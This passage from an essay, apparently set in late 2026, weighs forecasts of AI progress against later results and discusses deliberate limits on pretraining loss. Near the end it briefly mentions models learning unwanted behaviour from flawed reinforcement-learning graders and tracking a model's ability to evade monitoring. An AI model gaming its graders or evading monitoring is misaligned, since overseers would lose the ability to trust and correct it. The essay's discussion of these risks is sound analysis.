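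Ruthenis made more testable predictions than most. His doubt that longer reasoning would solve mathematics now looks wrong. In the discussion of his essay, he also expected that further training would only very slightly extend the length of task agents could handle. But METR's time horizon rose 18-fold, from 40 minutes in December 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. He had added that each extension would take steeply more compute than the last, which the rise doesn't refute, because companies were increasing their compute steeply too.

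His main claim, about work that is hard to check, is still unresolved. Several people in the discussion had given his overall picture a 60% to 80% chance of being right.

Respondents to the AAAI survey judged whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect every new model to be better than the last, so the survey wasn't a forecast that models would stop improving. It was unclear what counted as a current approach, since reasoning models were only six months old when the survey came out. Like Marcus's essay, the survey didn't mention GPT-6 or set a date, so GPT-6's release can't show whether the respondents were right.

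When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet predicted that a leading model would master it in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it. After Astra scored 99.9% within six months, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he had expected. His words appear in a Hacker News discussion started by intenex, where another commenter thought that six months instead of a year was hardly a surprise.

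Whether Chollet's forecast was right also depends on the harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which is a stricter measure, Fable 5.2 has reached only 81.2%. The year in his forecast has a few months left, and by that measure he may turn out to have been about right.

Some supporters of scaling argue from records like this that the next objection based on how language models work will probably fail, because all the earlier ones did. The record does justify asking critics for more than a list of things models can't do yet. But trends often end after many people have wrongly predicted their end, so those mistakes are only weak evidence about when a trend will stop.

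### Predictions of speed

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were generally a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18.

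Todd also scored his own forecasts. In March 2025 he predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software would all keep producing gains until 2028, which has held so far. His forecast of the abilities models would have by the end of 2026 if trends continued was too modest.

The 18 months Todd studied came after reasoning models arrived, when the record ECI score was rising more than twice as fast as before. Anyone who had extended the older trend would have underestimated progress. The same people might have overestimated it if Todd had scored them on the year after GPT-4's release, when no model beat GPT-4.

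Some forecasters did expect too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was about three hours. He saw no very large jumps, despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs larger than GPT-4's. The horizon still passed eight hours by the following February, only about six months later than in the fast scenario.

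The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made more detailed predictions in its scenario *AI 2027*. Two of its forecasters later graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% when more data came in. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

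Some forecasts overestimated how quickly models would improve, and others underestimated it. A forecast of a complete halt would have been less accurate than those of either the cautious experts or the optimistic company leaders.

### Extending trends and modelling inputs

The simplest way to forecast is to extend a recent trend, but the result depends heavily on the period chosen. According to ryan_greenblatt, time horizons doubled about every 210 days historically but every 135 days in 2025. Over two years, the slower rate makes horizons about 11 times longer and the faster rate makes them about 42 times longer, but neither calculation gives a probability that the trend will stop.

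Another way to forecast progress is to model what produces it. A forecaster estimates how fast computing power and research staff will grow, how much AI will speed up research, and how much harder each new improvement will be to find. This approach can allow for a slowdown before one appears in the scores. But small errors in the estimates can compound, because faster AI progress speeds up the research that produces further progress.

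The AI Futures Project's model recently underestimated, by a wide margin, how much AI would speed up AI progress. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

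When a model assigns such a low probability to something people then report, either the model or the report may be wrong. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall pace was 1.3 to 3 times normal. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would make the pace about 1.2 to 2.6 times normal. A shift to large-scale reinforcement learning might also explain some of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI.

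The forecasters mostly trusted METR and changed their views. They now expect AI to become what they call a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather keep it and have no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

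Several simpler calculations gave dates for the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Adjusting the full model to match METR's estimate moved its median to February 2027. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk of a wall, because all the simple calculations assume that a recent trend continues.

The forecasts have also changed quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter. The change followed new data and a shorter estimated doubling time, but he had also lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding would require, from three years to one. Because the forecast moved by more than a year in three months, its exact date shouldn't carry much weight.

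### Counting past generations

Someone who doesn't trust trends or models can simply count how often progress has stalled before. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this sort of problem in the 18th century. Suppose every step from one generation to the next has the same unknown chance of a stall, and that before looking at the record, we think every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n steps, of which s were stalls:

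chance that the next step is a stall = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule works as if we had already seen two extra steps, one with a stall and one without. It therefore gives 50% when there is no evidence, and never reaches 0% or 100%.

There have been four steps from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-6. If a stall means that a numbered model was no more capable overall than the one before, none of those steps was a stall, and the chance that the next one will be is 1/6, or about 17%. If we count OpenAI's nearly flat loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a stall, the chance is 2/6, or about 33%. Other definitions of a stall give very different answers.

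| What counts as a stall | Steps | Stalls | Chance for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model is no more capable overall | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| The same, but only for steps with about 100 times more compute | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| The loss hardly falls | 4 | 1 | 33% |
| The loss hardly falls, or a broad index is flat at launch | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| The new model still can't go on learning for years | 4 | 4 | 83% |

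The 50% figure counts Astra's flat score on Artificial Analysis' main index. Counting it would be a poor choice, because Astra was compared with a model released eight weeks earlier, not with GPT-5. The last row is about an ability that has never arrived, which is different from a halt in overall progress. But people use the word "wall" for both, and switching between the two meanings changes the answer from 17% to 83% without any new evidence about the models.

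Four cases are also very few. Four steps would pass without a stall 66% of the time if the true chance of a stall at each step were 10%, and 24% of the time if it were 30%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by less than three to one. The 17% also depends on the starting assumption. Another common choice, which gives more weight to very low and very high chances, lowers it to 10%.

The four steps also differed in method. OpenAI produced GPT-4 mainly with a much larger pretraining run, and GPT-5 mainly with more post-training. The company chooses the version numbers too, and it named the disappointing Orion model GPT-4.5. If it gives new whole numbers only to clearly better models, its whole-numbered models will never show a stall.

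The chance of a stall also grows the further ahead we look. If none of the past four steps stalled, Laplace's rule gives a 37.5% chance of at least one stall in the next three. If one of the four did, it gives 64%. But a stall of this kind may be temporary. OpenAI's loss started falling again, and its models kept gaining abilities in the meantime, so even a 64% chance of another such stall would be compatible with rapid progress.

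A 17% chance of a plateau in overall ability is a reasonable starting estimate for the next generation. Current evidence suggests a lower chance, and around 10% seems sensible, though it can't be calculated precisely. By November 2026, OpenAI already had an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least some of the next improvement in pretraining had already happened. The chance of a plateau should rise for later generations as growth in text and computing power slows.

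### What could happen in 2027?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has the most optimistic recent view. According to overfeed.news, he thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. Lorica notes that AI would contribute to these discoveries. Pachocki also expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

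OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 on 22 November 2026. The table shows when an internal model would reach that range at three rates.

| Fall in loss per year | Where the rate comes from | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | OpenAI's models since February 2026 | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| 0.041 | Average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | September 2027 | February 2028 |
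| 0.022 | OpenAI's models from 2022 to early 2026 | May 2028 | April 2029 |

The first and third rates are from Cotra and Denain. If OpenAI is still trying to lower its loss but has no model below 0.70 by the end of 2027, pretraining progress will have fallen below its average pace since GPT-4, which would be a fairly clear sign of a slowdown, though not of a complete stall.

Pretraining is a promising research field for AI agents because results are easy to score. An agent can propose a change, train a small model and check whether the loss fell. If 10,000 agents each tested an idea with 10²⁰ operations, together they would use 1% of the compute of a single training run of 10²⁶ operations.

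But some methods help small models and not large ones. If each agent needed a test with 10²³ operations, the total would be ten times that large run. Agents working on mathematics don't have this problem, because checking a proof takes little compute. Models also did badly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a new post-training method, even though that task had a clear score. An avalanche in 2027 is possible, but models would have to do better than they have in such tests.

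Raschka makes a more modest prediction, that the big companies will keep investing in pretraining.

One argument for a slowdown is that some of the recent gains can't be repeated. OpenAI may have been using up two years of delayed improvements in 2026, and a company can introduce reasoning models only once. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless AI made up for it.

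The Stanford AI100 study is a long-running project in which a panel of experts assesses the field. Its 2026 report concludes that scaling is reaching its limits, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. The report came out at least twelve days before OpenAI published figures showing that its models' loss was falling quickly. Those figures weaken the case that pretraining has already stalled, but the panel could still be right that bigger runs alone will bring smaller and smaller gains.

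The loss also has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki himself raised. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, going from 0.732 to 0.68 would remove 39% of the reducible loss. If the floor is 0.65, the same drop would remove 63%, and if it is above 0.68, no model can reach 0.68.

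### A limit that companies choose

A company might also deliberately stop lowering its loss. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until people have become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Altman supports the idea, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. A METR employee quoted there thinks loss would be a much better basis for limits than compute, because much of the recent speed-up seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

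A deliberate limit on training could look just like a wall on a chart of loss against time, because nobody would be completing larger or better-designed runs. Small experiments can keep improving under such a limit. If pretraining has stalled instead, companies do complete those larger or better-designed runs, but the loss falls less than predicted.

A limit on loss wouldn't necessarily stop models from becoming more capable. Kaplan, responding for Anthropic, welcomes Pachocki's proposal to limit loss but sees drawbacks. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 sooner than o3, although o3 was more capable. Companies could also make their loss look worse without weakening the model.

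Kaplan's third concern is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of training models to behave in ways people don't want. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the tasks a model practises on and the graders that score it), and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

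Ivanov's study of open-weight models gives a rough idea of how ability would change if loss stopped falling. At a fixed loss, these models' ECI scores still rose about half as fast as the best models' scores rose overall. Larsen and colleagues think current base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, ability could rise a great deal even with a flat loss curve.

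A deliberate limit could also lead to a sudden jump later. Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, even if they couldn't use them in their largest runs. If the companies then lifted the limit, or one of them broke it, the loss could fall quickly towards where it would have been without the limit. The curve would look much like OpenAI's from 2023 to 2026. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because a delay gives people more time to prepare, but they would prefer one that also restricted research on better training methods.

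Other limits would slow progress without capping what models can do. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

These proposals make it harder to interpret a future plateau. Suppose there is a 17% chance that overall ability stalls for technical reasons in the next generation, and an independent 20% chance that companies agree on limits strict enough to hold it flat. The chance of a plateau would then be about a third, and if one occurred, the chance that a technical stall had happened would be only about half. The 20% is just an example, since nobody has a good estimate of whether companies would agree to such limits or keep to them. To tell the two causes apart, outsiders would need to know which training runs the companies had attempted, which companies rarely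 publish.
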